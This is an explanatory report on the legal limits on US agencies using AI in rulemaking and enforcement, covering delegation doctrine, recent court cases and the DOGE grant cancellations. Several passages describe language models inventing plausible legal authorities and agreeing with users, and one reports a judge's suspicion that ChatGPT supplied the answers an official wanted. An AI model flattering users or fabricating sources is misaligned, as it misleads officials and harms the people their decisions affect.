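# Accountability limits on delegating rulemaking and enforcement to AI systems

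## How rules are made and enforced, and who answers for them

Governments do much of their work through administrative agencies, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency or a state benefits office, using powers that a legislature gave them by statute. Agencies make general, binding rules (rulemaking) and apply them to particular people and firms by inspecting, investigating, charging, penalising or cutting benefits (enforcement). Staff now use artificial intelligence in both jobs, for instance to sort public comments, draft regulatory text or choose whom to investigate. An official who issues a rule or a penalty has to be able to answer for it, and it is not obvious how much of the work that official can hand to software and still answer for the result in a meaningful way.

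In the United States, the central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets how federal agencies make rules and how courts review agencies' actions. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule as an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the agency's final decision on any other matter, such as a licence application, and adjudication is the process that leads to it. If a transport agency requires every heavy truck to carry a certain brake, that requirement is a rule, and a fine on one haulier whose trucks lack the brake is an order. The earlier choice to inspect that haulier and not its competitors fits neither definition comfortably. Agencies usually make this choice without publishing reasons or holding a hearing, and courts seldom review it separately, so the haulier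 can challenge the fine but usually not the inspection. Software can blur these distinctions. If a program flags every haulier above some risk score, the cut-off applies to the whole industry from then on, much as a rule does, even though nobody published it as one.

### The chain of authority

Federal agencies get their authority to make rules from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives technical expertise as perhaps the main reason for delegating, since agency staff can settle details that legislators cannot. A valid rule binds people and courts as a statute does. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that the agency "stands in the place of Congress and makes law." Members of Congress, who answer to voters, can still rewrite the agency's powers, overturn a rule through a fast-track resolution, refuse to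 fund its enforcement, or call officials to a hearing. A longstanding complaint is that the people who write rules are less directly accountable to voters than the legislators who delegated the power.

The agency head, such as a cabinet secretary or a commission, holds the delegated power and answers to the President, Congress and, when someone sues, a court. For ninety years Congress could protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal by the President. The Supreme Court ended that arrangement on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the decision as an attempt to make responsibility easier to trace by concentrating it in one elected person.

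Staff below the agency head do the research, drafting and analysis. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes two posts with particular responsibility. A Regulatory Policy Officer, generally a political appointee, reports to the agency head and can approve policy positions or get them approved. A "Regulatory Second", traditionally a senior career official, should check each draft against the Administrative Procedure Act and other law before it leaves the agency. That duty is the same whether a junior lawyer, a consulting firm or a language model produced the draft.

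Agencies also pay private contractors for rulemaking work. Bridget Dooling and Rachel Potter, whose work appears in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking*, found contractors doing a wide variety of tasks, sometimes extensively. Procurement law limits what agencies can contract out. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* bars them from using contracts for "inherently governmental functions", such as determining the content and application of regulations.

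Helping to develop a regulation is a different matter, according to ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. A contractor may tabulate comments, prepare an impact analysis or write a first draft, provided that officials supervise the work more closely than usual and decide the content themselves. Contractors answer to the agency through their contracts, and the ethics laws for federal employees mostly do not reach them. ACUS therefore wants agencies to disclose a contractor's role when the work comes close to the governmental core. (The wording of the procurement rules may change: *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, lists this part among those under revision.)

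Software comes at the end of the chain and cannot be held accountable. A court cannot put it under oath, and a superior cannot discipline it. The company that supplies it owes the agency little beyond what the contract provides. Contractors often build the software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses that had details about their development. An official further up the chain must therefore be responsible for the output, either the one who chose to rely on it or the one who signed the result.

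### A federal rule from proposal to court

Staff first gather evidence, compare alternatives, and write the regulatory text and a preamble, the published explanation of the agency's reasons. If the rule is "significant", the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB, before the public sees it. President Reagan set up this central review in 1981, and its present form is based on a 1993 order by President Clinton. A rule can be significant because it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or because it raises novel legal or policy issues, and OIRA decides whether it qualifies. OIRA's reviewers examine the cost-benefit analysis where the order requires one, circulate the draft to other agencies, and check it against the President's policies. Since April 2025, OMB has required independent commissions to submit their rules too, with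 an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* describes a memorandum of October 21, 2025, that shortened the review of repeals. OIRA now allows 28 days to review deregulatory actions, and at most 14 where it regards the old rule as unlawful on its face, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. The memorandum also encourages agencies to repeal rules without asking for public comment.

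Under the ordinary procedure, called notice and comment, an agency asks the public for its views on a proposed rule. It publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as published by the National Archives, requires the notice to cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or the subjects and issues involved. Anyone interested may then submit written data, views or arguments, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. Officials must consider the comments and answer the significant points, and they may change the proposal as a result.

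A significant final rule goes back to OIRA. The agency then publishes it with its responses to the comments and what the APA calls a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. These statements are now rarely concise. Caputo cites the recent revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. An agency with a shrinking staff might understandably want software to do some of that reading and writing.

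Agencies can issue some rules without notice and comment. The exceptions cover guidance, internal management, military and foreign affairs, and public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. An agency may also go straight to a final rule if it finds good cause, meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The exception for grants and benefits probably matters most for automation, because software that decides benefit claims may be applying rules the public never had a chance to comment on.

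A person harmed by a final rule can usually sue. Section 706 of the APA ("Scope of review") directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave a rational explanation. Judges work from the administrative record, the materials the agency had when it decided, so reasons that lawyers offer later ordinarily do not count. Courts also set aside a rule if it exceeds the agency's statutory power, if it violates a constitutional right or if the agency skipped a required procedure. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

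Enforcement is a shorter process than rulemaking. An inspector or investigator opens a case, the agency proposes a penalty or stops a payment, and the person affected contests it before an agency adjudicator or in court. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), agencies have had to seek some civil penalties in federal court with a jury.

### Three questions about any decision

These procedures serve accountability, which means that an outsider should be able to find out who decided on any official act, why they did so, and how the people it affects can contest it.

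The first two require what Caputo calls "scrutability", which means that outsiders can identify the responsible official or institution and understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind the decision. Caputo treats this as a precondition of accountability, because nobody can review or punish an act they cannot understand or attribute. Contesting the act also requires a remedy, which, depending on the case, might be a comment on a proposed rule, a petition to amend or repeal an existing one (a right the APA guarantees), an appeal or a lawsuit.

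In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether individual grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. They told it to reply in fewer than 120 characters, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). That limit left little room for reasons. A grantee would also have had trouble finding out whether the endowment, the DOGE employee or the chatbot had made the decision. The method became public only because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

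Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour-movement body, told the same outlet's reporter and a panel audience that courts may struggle with such systems because nobody necessarily knows what steps led to the output. This concern can be overstated, since judges cannot read a civil servant's mind either and mostly judge the reasons on the record. Review is harder when the stated reasons are not the ones that produced the decision.

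### Language models and the four degrees of involvement

Much of the current interest concerns large language models (LLMs), systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that generate text from patterns learned in very large bodies of writing. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, describes the traits that matter most to an agency. An LLM produces text that is statistically likely, so its errors read as smoothly as its correct statements; an invented court case looks just like a real one. It also tends to agree with the user. An official who asks for arguments for repeal will get some, possibly weak ones, and a premise that the official introduced early in a conversation can turn into background that later answers leave unexamined. Finally, chance plays a part in the output, so the same question can bring different answers on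 different runs. Ascher suggests exploiting this by asking more than once, because disagreement between the answers reveals uncertainty. (Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake.)

Error rates differ between models and between tasks, and they have fallen as models have improved. Systems do better when given the relevant documents. Ascher reports that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally declined to make objectively wrong legal arguments when instructed to be candid. An agency therefore needs error rates for the model it uses, measured on the task it intends to delegate.

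Checking an AI system's output does not get easier as errors become rarer. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. Ascher would have agencies supervise an LLM roughly as they supervise a junior employee, with real review and enough staff time for it. The comparison works for supervision but not for responsibility, because a junior lawyer, unlike an LLM, has professional duties and can lose the job.

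Skerry (2026) doubts that such review is practical, because verifying a machine-built rulemaking record would likely take longer than having experts build it. Skerry wrote the memo, *Don't Believe the Hype*, for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry's argument seems right for some tasks and wrong for others. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule fits the holding of one case, but checking a model's conclusion that the rule fits every relevant precedent may mean doing the research again.

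How much rests on the review depends on the part AI plays, which can take four degrees:

1. Assisting staff. The system searches, sorts or summarises, and officials write and decide. Comment sorting is an old example of the work itself: contractors once photocopied comments and clipped them into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive.
2. Drafting for approval. The system writes text that an official can accept, edit or reject, as in the US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini.
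3. Deciding. The output takes effect on a person or firm without an official judging the case, as happened when Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts automatically.
4. Changing the rule's content over time. The system applies a standard, and an update or further training shifts what that standard demands. Caputo argues that a large enough update, a material model change, amounts to amending the rule and should require new procedure.

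An agency may delegate more to an AI system than its records show. If an official approves every draft without examining it (rubber-stamping), a system recorded as a drafting tool is in practice making the decisions. A system that only writes summaries can also determine the outcome if it leaves out an objection that would have changed the official's mind.

### How much agencies use AI

A December 2022 statute requires federal agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses. The consolidated list for 2025, last updated on April 14, 2026, contains 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. About half, 1,818, had been deployed or were being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases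 in the US federal government* (2026). Press reports put the growth over 2024 at 105% and Brookings at 69%. These figures differ because the press used a 2024 total of 1,757, while the Brookings percentages imply roughly 2,130.

The inventory omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not report, and Brookings notes that it also omits DOGE's AI projects. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify certain common uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. An agency may therefore have no separate entry for a rule-writer's use of a commercial chatbot to edit a preamble, so the inventory is a poor guide to how much AI is used in drafting rules.

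In 2024 agencies had to flag AI systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but for 2025 the high-impact label applied only if the output was "the principal basis" for the outcome. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their flag, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the output was not the principal basis. An agency can say that of any system whose output an official formally approves, however little the official reviews it. Among the deployed uses that kept or gained the label, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

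## Whether the law lets an agency hand the decision over

An agency that wants a model to take over a decision first has to ask whether it may give that decision away. Nondelegation is the limit on what power Congress can give an agency. An agency that lets someone else use that power is subdelegating, which has separate rules. Courts have been lenient with Congress and fairly strict with agencies that pass decisions to outsiders, so most of the legal risk in automation comes from the agency's choice to subdelegate.

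### What Congress can give away

The Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), an importer of barium dioxide argued that Congress had broken this rule by letting the President change tariffs. The statute required the President to set duties that would equalise production costs in the United States and the competing country, and it capped each change at half the existing rate. President Coolidge had used it to raise the duty from four cents a pound to six. Chief Justice Taft upheld the statute because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow.

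Congress rarely gives agencies anything so precise today. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) gave examples: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may outlaw practices that are "unfair or deceptive", and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The Court has struck down statutes for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935.

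Opponents of broad delegation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would revive the limit on how much power Congress can hand to agencies. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Carriers must pay into it, but Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3, reading the word "sufficient" in the statute as both a floor and a ceiling on what the FCC may collect. Caputo counts this among the cases in which the justices left agencies alone. Gorsuch dissented, and in *Slaughter* he again urged the Court to start enforcing the limit. For now, a challenger who argues that Congress delegated too much power will usually lose, whether or not the agency uses AI.

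The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the principle guiding an agency's discretion must come from Congress, so an agency cannot cure an over-broad grant of power by adopting a narrower reading of the statute. Presumably, it cannot do so by giving an AI system a detailed prompt or a mathematical target either.

Courts are stricter about delegation to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the miners' representatives, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The justices objected especially to giving private parties power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

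This issue also came up in *Consumers' Research*, because the FCC relies on a private non-profit company to project how much money the fund needs each quarter. The projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing them. The appeals court had seen signs of rubber-stamping. The Supreme Court found the arrangement lawful because the FCC stays in charge: it appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures, and FCC rules forbid the company to make policy. That standard is generous to anyone defending the use of AI, since an agency's power to overrule its helper seems to matter more than how often it uses that power. But the company mostly did arithmetic under detailed rules, and an agency would be unwise to rely on the case for anything that takes judgment.

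Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims "extraordinary" regulatory power must point to clear authority from Congress. The leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned an attempt to shift electricity generation away from coal. Whether the doctrine applies depends on the power claimed, so an agency does not need special permission merely because a model helped write an ordinary rule. A model that searches the statute book for unused powers could still cause trouble, because it will tend to turn up old, broadly worded provisions, and courts are most suspicious when an agency discovers a sweeping new power in one of those.

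### What an agency can pass on

The main authority on subdelegation to outsiders is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The FCC had to decide where new telephone companies needed access to parts of the established companies' networks. It left much of that decision to state regulators, who would make it market by market, and the court held that this was unlawful. An official may normally delegate work to subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise, but an agency may delegate to outsiders, public or private, only with affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The judges worried that the public would lose track of who was responsible and that outsiders might pursue their own goals.

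An agency may legally gather facts through others, take their advice, or make another body's approval a reasonable condition of its own approval. It may not rubber-stamp the advice. If someone else really makes the decision, the agency cannot make the arrangement lawful by vaguely claiming to have the final say.

An AI model is not a subordinate, because it holds no office, and it is not obviously an "outside entity" either. Its uses are easier to classify. An agency that uses a model to extract accident figures from 3,000 company filings is gathering facts, and one that uses a model to recommend an outcome is getting advice. Both uses should be lawful if an official then makes the decision.

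How closely the official must review the output is less certain, since *U.S. Telecom* forbids rubber-stamping and *Consumers' Research* tolerated approval by silence. The most plausible way to reconcile the two decisions is by the amount of judgment involved. In *Consumers' Research*, the private administrator applied rules the FCC had already written, whereas the state regulators in *U.S. Telecom* would have had real choices to make. An agency's argument for light review therefore weakens as the output requires more judgment.

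### Who controls the agency after *Slaughter*

These rules assume that the agency's head is the one deciding, and since *Slaughter* the President can generally dismiss that person at will. The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a provision under which FTC commissioners could lose their posts only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the commission writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues for penalties, all of which are executive work, and that officers who do such work "exercise the President's power, not their own". The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve and certain specialised courts are different. (In a separate ruling that day, described in Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve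 official argue her case before firing her.)

Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that the agencies keep their rulemaking and judicial powers, now under one person's control. Congress delegated those powers by simple majority, but a President who wanted to keep them could veto a bill taking them back, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that Congress had built these commissions so that some decisions would rest on judgment and expertise, not only on who is in office.

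The President can now fire a commissioner for refusing to adopt an AI system the White House favours or to accept that system's output. The President could also press many agencies to use the same model with the same instructions, which would make policy more uniform but would also spread any error in the model to all of them.

It is less clear whether *Slaughter* lets the President's aides make the decision themselves. The case settled who can be fired but left open who may exercise a power that Congress gave to a named official, although government lawyers will surely quote the line about the President's power.

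The majority's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with decisions that nobody examines. It holds that accountability runs through what James Madison called a "chain of dependence", from the lowest officers to the President and from the President to the public. A President can correct a decision only if somebody has noticed it, and the chain gives no reason to expect that when no official reads an AI system's output. The same limit applies even if software is easier to control than staff because an administration can switch it off or give it new instructions in an afternoon.

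### Whether software is a delegate at all

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that an agency using an algorithm has not delegated anything to it. They were writing about the machine learning common at the time, which finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. To build such a system, someone has to write its objective as a formula. Roughly, the computer looks for the prediction rule f that minimizes the total error over past cases, Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where xᵢ is what the agency knew about case i, yᵢ is how the case turned out, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A tax agency might let y record whether an audit found unpaid tax, and set L ten times higher for a missed evader than for a wasted audit.

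Officials make those choices, and the resulting formula is far more exact than "public interest". The algorithm also has no business of its own to favour, unlike the coal producers, whose business interests made them dangerous delegates. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that it resembles a measuring instrument more than an official, and people don't regard an environmental agency's use of air monitors as a delegation of power.

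This seems right for the systems described, except that under *Whitman* the agency's formula cannot substitute for a principle that Congress failed to supply. This exception rarely matters, because almost every statute passes the test for having such a principle.

Large language models are a harder case because they have the wrong kind of objective. The main stage of training adjusts the model to predict the next word of a text by minimising −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), a penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. The developer then tunes the model with examples and ratings of its answers. Neither stage sets a goal for truck brakes or tax evasion. The agency's purpose enters only through the prompt, which is ordinary prose, and the model interprets any vague word in it according to its training, an interpretation that nobody at the agency chose or can look up.

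Instructing a model in prose is easier to defend for narrow sorting tasks than for open-ended ones. Statutes are also prose, often vague, and courts accept them. A prompt that quotes the statutory criteria, defines its terms and gives worked examples might guide a model about as closely as a manual guides a junior employee, and officials can test the results on cases they have already decided. But when Congress writes "public interest", it also names an officer to give the phrase meaning. If nobody at the agency has defined a vague word in a prompt, its effective definition comes from the model's training.

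A private firm usually does that training. The supplier picks the data, sets standing instructions and decides when to release a new version, so it has some of the influence over outcomes that concerned the court in *U.S. Telecom*. The conflict of interest in *Carter Coal* is a serious worry if the rule affects the supplier's customers or rivals, but a minor one if the supplier has no stake in the matter. An agency that rents a commercial model also has far less control over the supplier than the FCC has over its private helper, whose board it appoints.

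The agency still controls whether an LLM's output takes effect, and that kind of control was central in *Consumers' Research*. The argument that an LLM is a tool therefore holds only while officials define the task, check the answers and can reject them.

### The humanities grants case

In May 2026, Judge McMahon of a federal court in New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. It was the largest mass termination in the endowment's history.

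Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities in 1965 and gave its chairperson the power to award grants, normally after a recommendation from a council of mostly private citizens. In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". The endowment's staff reviewed the awards made under President Biden and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the endowment's leaders and soon took over the review. Neither had experience managing grants or judging humanities projects.

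Fox used ChatGPT to review the grants that staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he submitted the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer factually within 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term, and never looked at the grant applications.

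ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of Roman legislation, reasoning that it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also flagged the digitising of old Boston Pops concert recordings, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. McMahon suspected that the model had inferred from the repeated requests which answers Fox wanted and supplied them. This is possible, since LLMs tend to agree with their users, but the judge did not cite any test of it. The question alone may explain much of the result, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture or identity, and the words "at all" made any connection enough.

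Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons on the lists. On April 1, 2025, he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared around 40. McDonald did not sign the termination letters. DOGE staff drafted them, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

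The court almost missed this evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as its record, none of which mentioned keyword searches, ChatGPT or DOGE's part in the choices. It handed over some 3,700 more after Judge McMahon ordered a fuller search. In 2025, before that evidence came out, she had found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to show that DOGE acted without authority, but they won on that point a year later.

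The judgment rests on three grounds:

- Lack of statutory authority. Congress had given DOGE no power over the endowment's grants, and an executive order could not supply it. The government had itself told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". As evidence of who really decided, McMahon pointed out that Fox prepared the final lists, that DOGE overrode McDonald's objections, and that McDonald could not explain why some grants survived.
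- Free speech. The endowment pays for private scholarship, and officials may not withdraw that money because they dislike the views they think a project expresses. They had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because the review had tied them to DEI.
- Equal protection. The plaintiffs had argued that the keyword and AI searches picked out grants by race, sex and similar characteristics, and the judge ruled in their favour on this claim too.

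The court did not decide the plaintiffs' further claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had suggested that such claims about cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the government, and the plaintiffs could get the same relief on their other claims. The case therefore does not establish that a one-line answer from a chatbot is inadequate reasoning.

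McMahon held that Fox and Cavanaugh lacked authority, not that relying on ChatGPT is an unlawful delegation. If McDonald had run the same prompt and freely adopted the results, the objection to DOGE's role would not have applied. The free-speech violation would have remained, and so would a conflict with the statute, because Congress had told the endowment to support work reflecting the country's diversity.

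The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this defence, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT. If the model is only a tool, as Coglianese and Lehr argue, officials who use it have not given their power away, but they also cannot blame the model for how they used that power.

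The ruling bars the administration from enforcing the terminations, CBS News reported. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, says the ruling covers every affected grantee because the guild's suit was a class action. The ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) filed a related appeal in August 2025, after the judge dismissed part of its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns different claims, about the endowment's closed offices and abolished programmes, and the court scheduled argument for May 29, 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

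### Australia and Germany

An Australian court reached nearly the opposite result on whether an agency is responsible for what its software produces. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter saying that paying a lump sum of about A$839,000 by a certain date would clear a tax debt, including interest. The taxpayer borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and demanded the rest of the interest. An officer had entered some details into a template system that generated the letter, and had not read it before it went out.

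Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no official had ever concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that this idea of a decision fits poorly with a government that increasingly acts through automated systems. The dissent is more persuasive on fairness, because a citizen cannot tell from a letter whether anyone thought about its contents, and the majority's rule lets the agency disown its carelessness.

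Legislation can let an agency hand a decision to a computer program by treating the program's decision as the responsible official's own. Australia's social security law does this for approved programs. The person affected then has a decision to appeal against, but the law does not ensure that an official has looked at the case.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate an individual decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An official must therefore stay involved when the law says the authority "may" grant an exemption, which gives it discretion, or when the law sets a contested standard such as "reliable," which may give it a margin of judgment.

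Section 35a is clearer than anything in the American cases, and an agency can apply it before buying a system. But it covers only full automation, so it may not apply if an official clicks "approve" without considering the decision. It is also an ordinary law, so the legislature can permit more automation in a later statute.

### A fee, a safety limit and a licence

Suppose a statute sets a licence fee at the agency's yearly costs divided by the number of licence holders. Calculating the fee takes no judgment, so a program can do it, and even a private contractor can run the program, much as a private company projects the needs of the FCC's Universal Service Fund. Germany would allow full automation if a legal provision permitted it. Ordinary software suits the job better than an LLM because it gives the same answer every time and anyone can redo the calculation. The agency should check whether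 the statute also lets officials reduce the fee for hardship, because that decision involves discretion. A letter that granted a reduction by accident would raise the dispute in *Pintarich* again.

Setting a safety limit, such as the permitted level of a solvent in workplace air, involves much more judgment. Congress can delegate that judgment in broad terms. *Whitman* upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A model may extract results from toxicology studies, estimate the illnesses expected at each level and set out the costs, but Congress left the official to decide how much risk workers should bear. An official who asks a model for the right number and adopts it is rubber-stamping in the sense of *U.S. Telecom*, whether or not a model counts as an outsider. It would help the agency to show which alternatives the official considered and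 why the official rejected them. If the limit would close down an industry, the agency should also expect a court to demand clear authority from Congress. Section 35a would not help here, because it concerns individual decisions, not general rules.

Revoking a licence is the riskiest of these tasks to automate. The statute usually says who may revoke and on what grounds, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally entitles the holder to written notice and a chance to comply first, with exceptions for wilful violations and urgent public need. A model can flag missed inspections and assemble the file. But asking it whether the holder is "unsafe", with no definition and only a summary, would repeat Fox's method in a decision that affects someone's livelihood. German law would forbid full automation wherever the authority can choose between revoking and a milder step. An American court would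 want to know whether the official could have refused the model's recommendation and can explain why this holder lost the licence when a similar holder kept theirs.

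## Drafting a rule with a language model

An agency can have a language model write much of a rule and still make the decision itself. Drafting a federal rule involves identifying a problem, comparing ways to address it, writing the binding text, explaining that text in a preamble, and estimating the costs. A language model can help with every step, but staff still have to settle some part of each one themselves.

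### What a model can do at each step

Suppose a transport agency suspects that the brakes on older heavy trucks fail too often. A language model can read thousands of inspection reports and crash narratives, pick out the ones that mention brakes and group them by cause, work that might take staff months. It can also compare the existing brake rule with the statute behind it and flag passages that look outdated. Staff still have to work out whether there is a problem, because older trucks might turn up in the reports only because inspectors stop them more often.

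Cary Coglianese thinks the government uses too little AI, but he told a 2025 event that these tools are generally poor at causal judgments and so cannot settle whether a regulation is working, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a much better model can't determine, for example, how newer trucks compare with older ones if nobody recorded how often inspectors stopped them.

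The agency could require new brakes, more frequent inspections or a warning light, or leave the rule alone. A model is good at adding options and at arguing against whichever one the staff prefer. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends asking the model for objections before asking for a conclusion. It also recommends showing reviewers the prompts, because a leading question is easier to spot in the prompt than in the answer. Choosing an option means deciding how much hauliers should pay to prevent a given number of deaths, and Congress gave that decision to an official.

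Rule text is usually the shortest part of a rulemaking document, and it is the part that binds people. A model can keep defined terms consistent and repair cross-references after someone deletes a section. It can also propose a weight above which a truck counts as heavy, but an official should choose that number deliberately because it determines which firms have to buy new brakes. At a demonstration for Transportation Department staff in December 2025, a presenter typed a topic into Google's Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One attendee told ProPublica that it appeared to lack the rule text.

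A model saves the most typing in the preamble. The same presenter reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". This attitude is risky because a court will judge the rule by the reasons in its preamble. A model can turn a page of notes into twenty fluent pages. If there are no notes, it will still supply plausible reasons, and staff must then decide whether those were the agency's actual reasons.

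Estimating costs is partly arithmetic, and a model can build the spreadsheet. In an invented example, new brakes would cost the industry $400 million a year, faulty brakes cause 3,000 crashes a year, and avoiding one crash is worth $2 million. If the new brakes prevent 10% of those crashes, the benefit is 300 × $2 million = $600 million, and the rule is worth its cost. If they prevent 5%, the benefit is $300 million, which is less than the cost. Someone has to defend the 10% with a trial or good accident data. Staff also need to check the inputs. Government Executive cited an investigation which found that a tool a DOGE engineer built to choose Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation had valued some contracts worth $35,000 at $34 million.

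### The plan to rescind half of federal regulations

DOGE had the most ambitious drafting plan. *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025) reposted the Washington Post's account of a slide presentation dated July 1, 2025. DOGE proposed to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and estimated that 100,000 of them could be eliminated. Agencies would finish their lists of regulations to eliminate by September 1, and the project would end on January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration.

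The tool mainly looked for regulations that no statute required. The lack of a requirement is a weak reason for repeal, because Congress often permits an agency to regulate without ordering it to. DOGE partly recognised this by classing 12% of regulations as not required by law but needed by the agency. It classed 50% as not required and 38% as required.

DOGE put the work of repealing 100,000 regulations at 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each, and claimed that the tool would save 93% of it. The Post could not tell where these figures came from. The housing department later released a version of the slides, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), with average hours for a single regulatory section:

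| Task | Staff alone | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Analysing and answering 100,000 or more comments | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Drafting the final rule | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Total | 30 hours | 1.2 hours |

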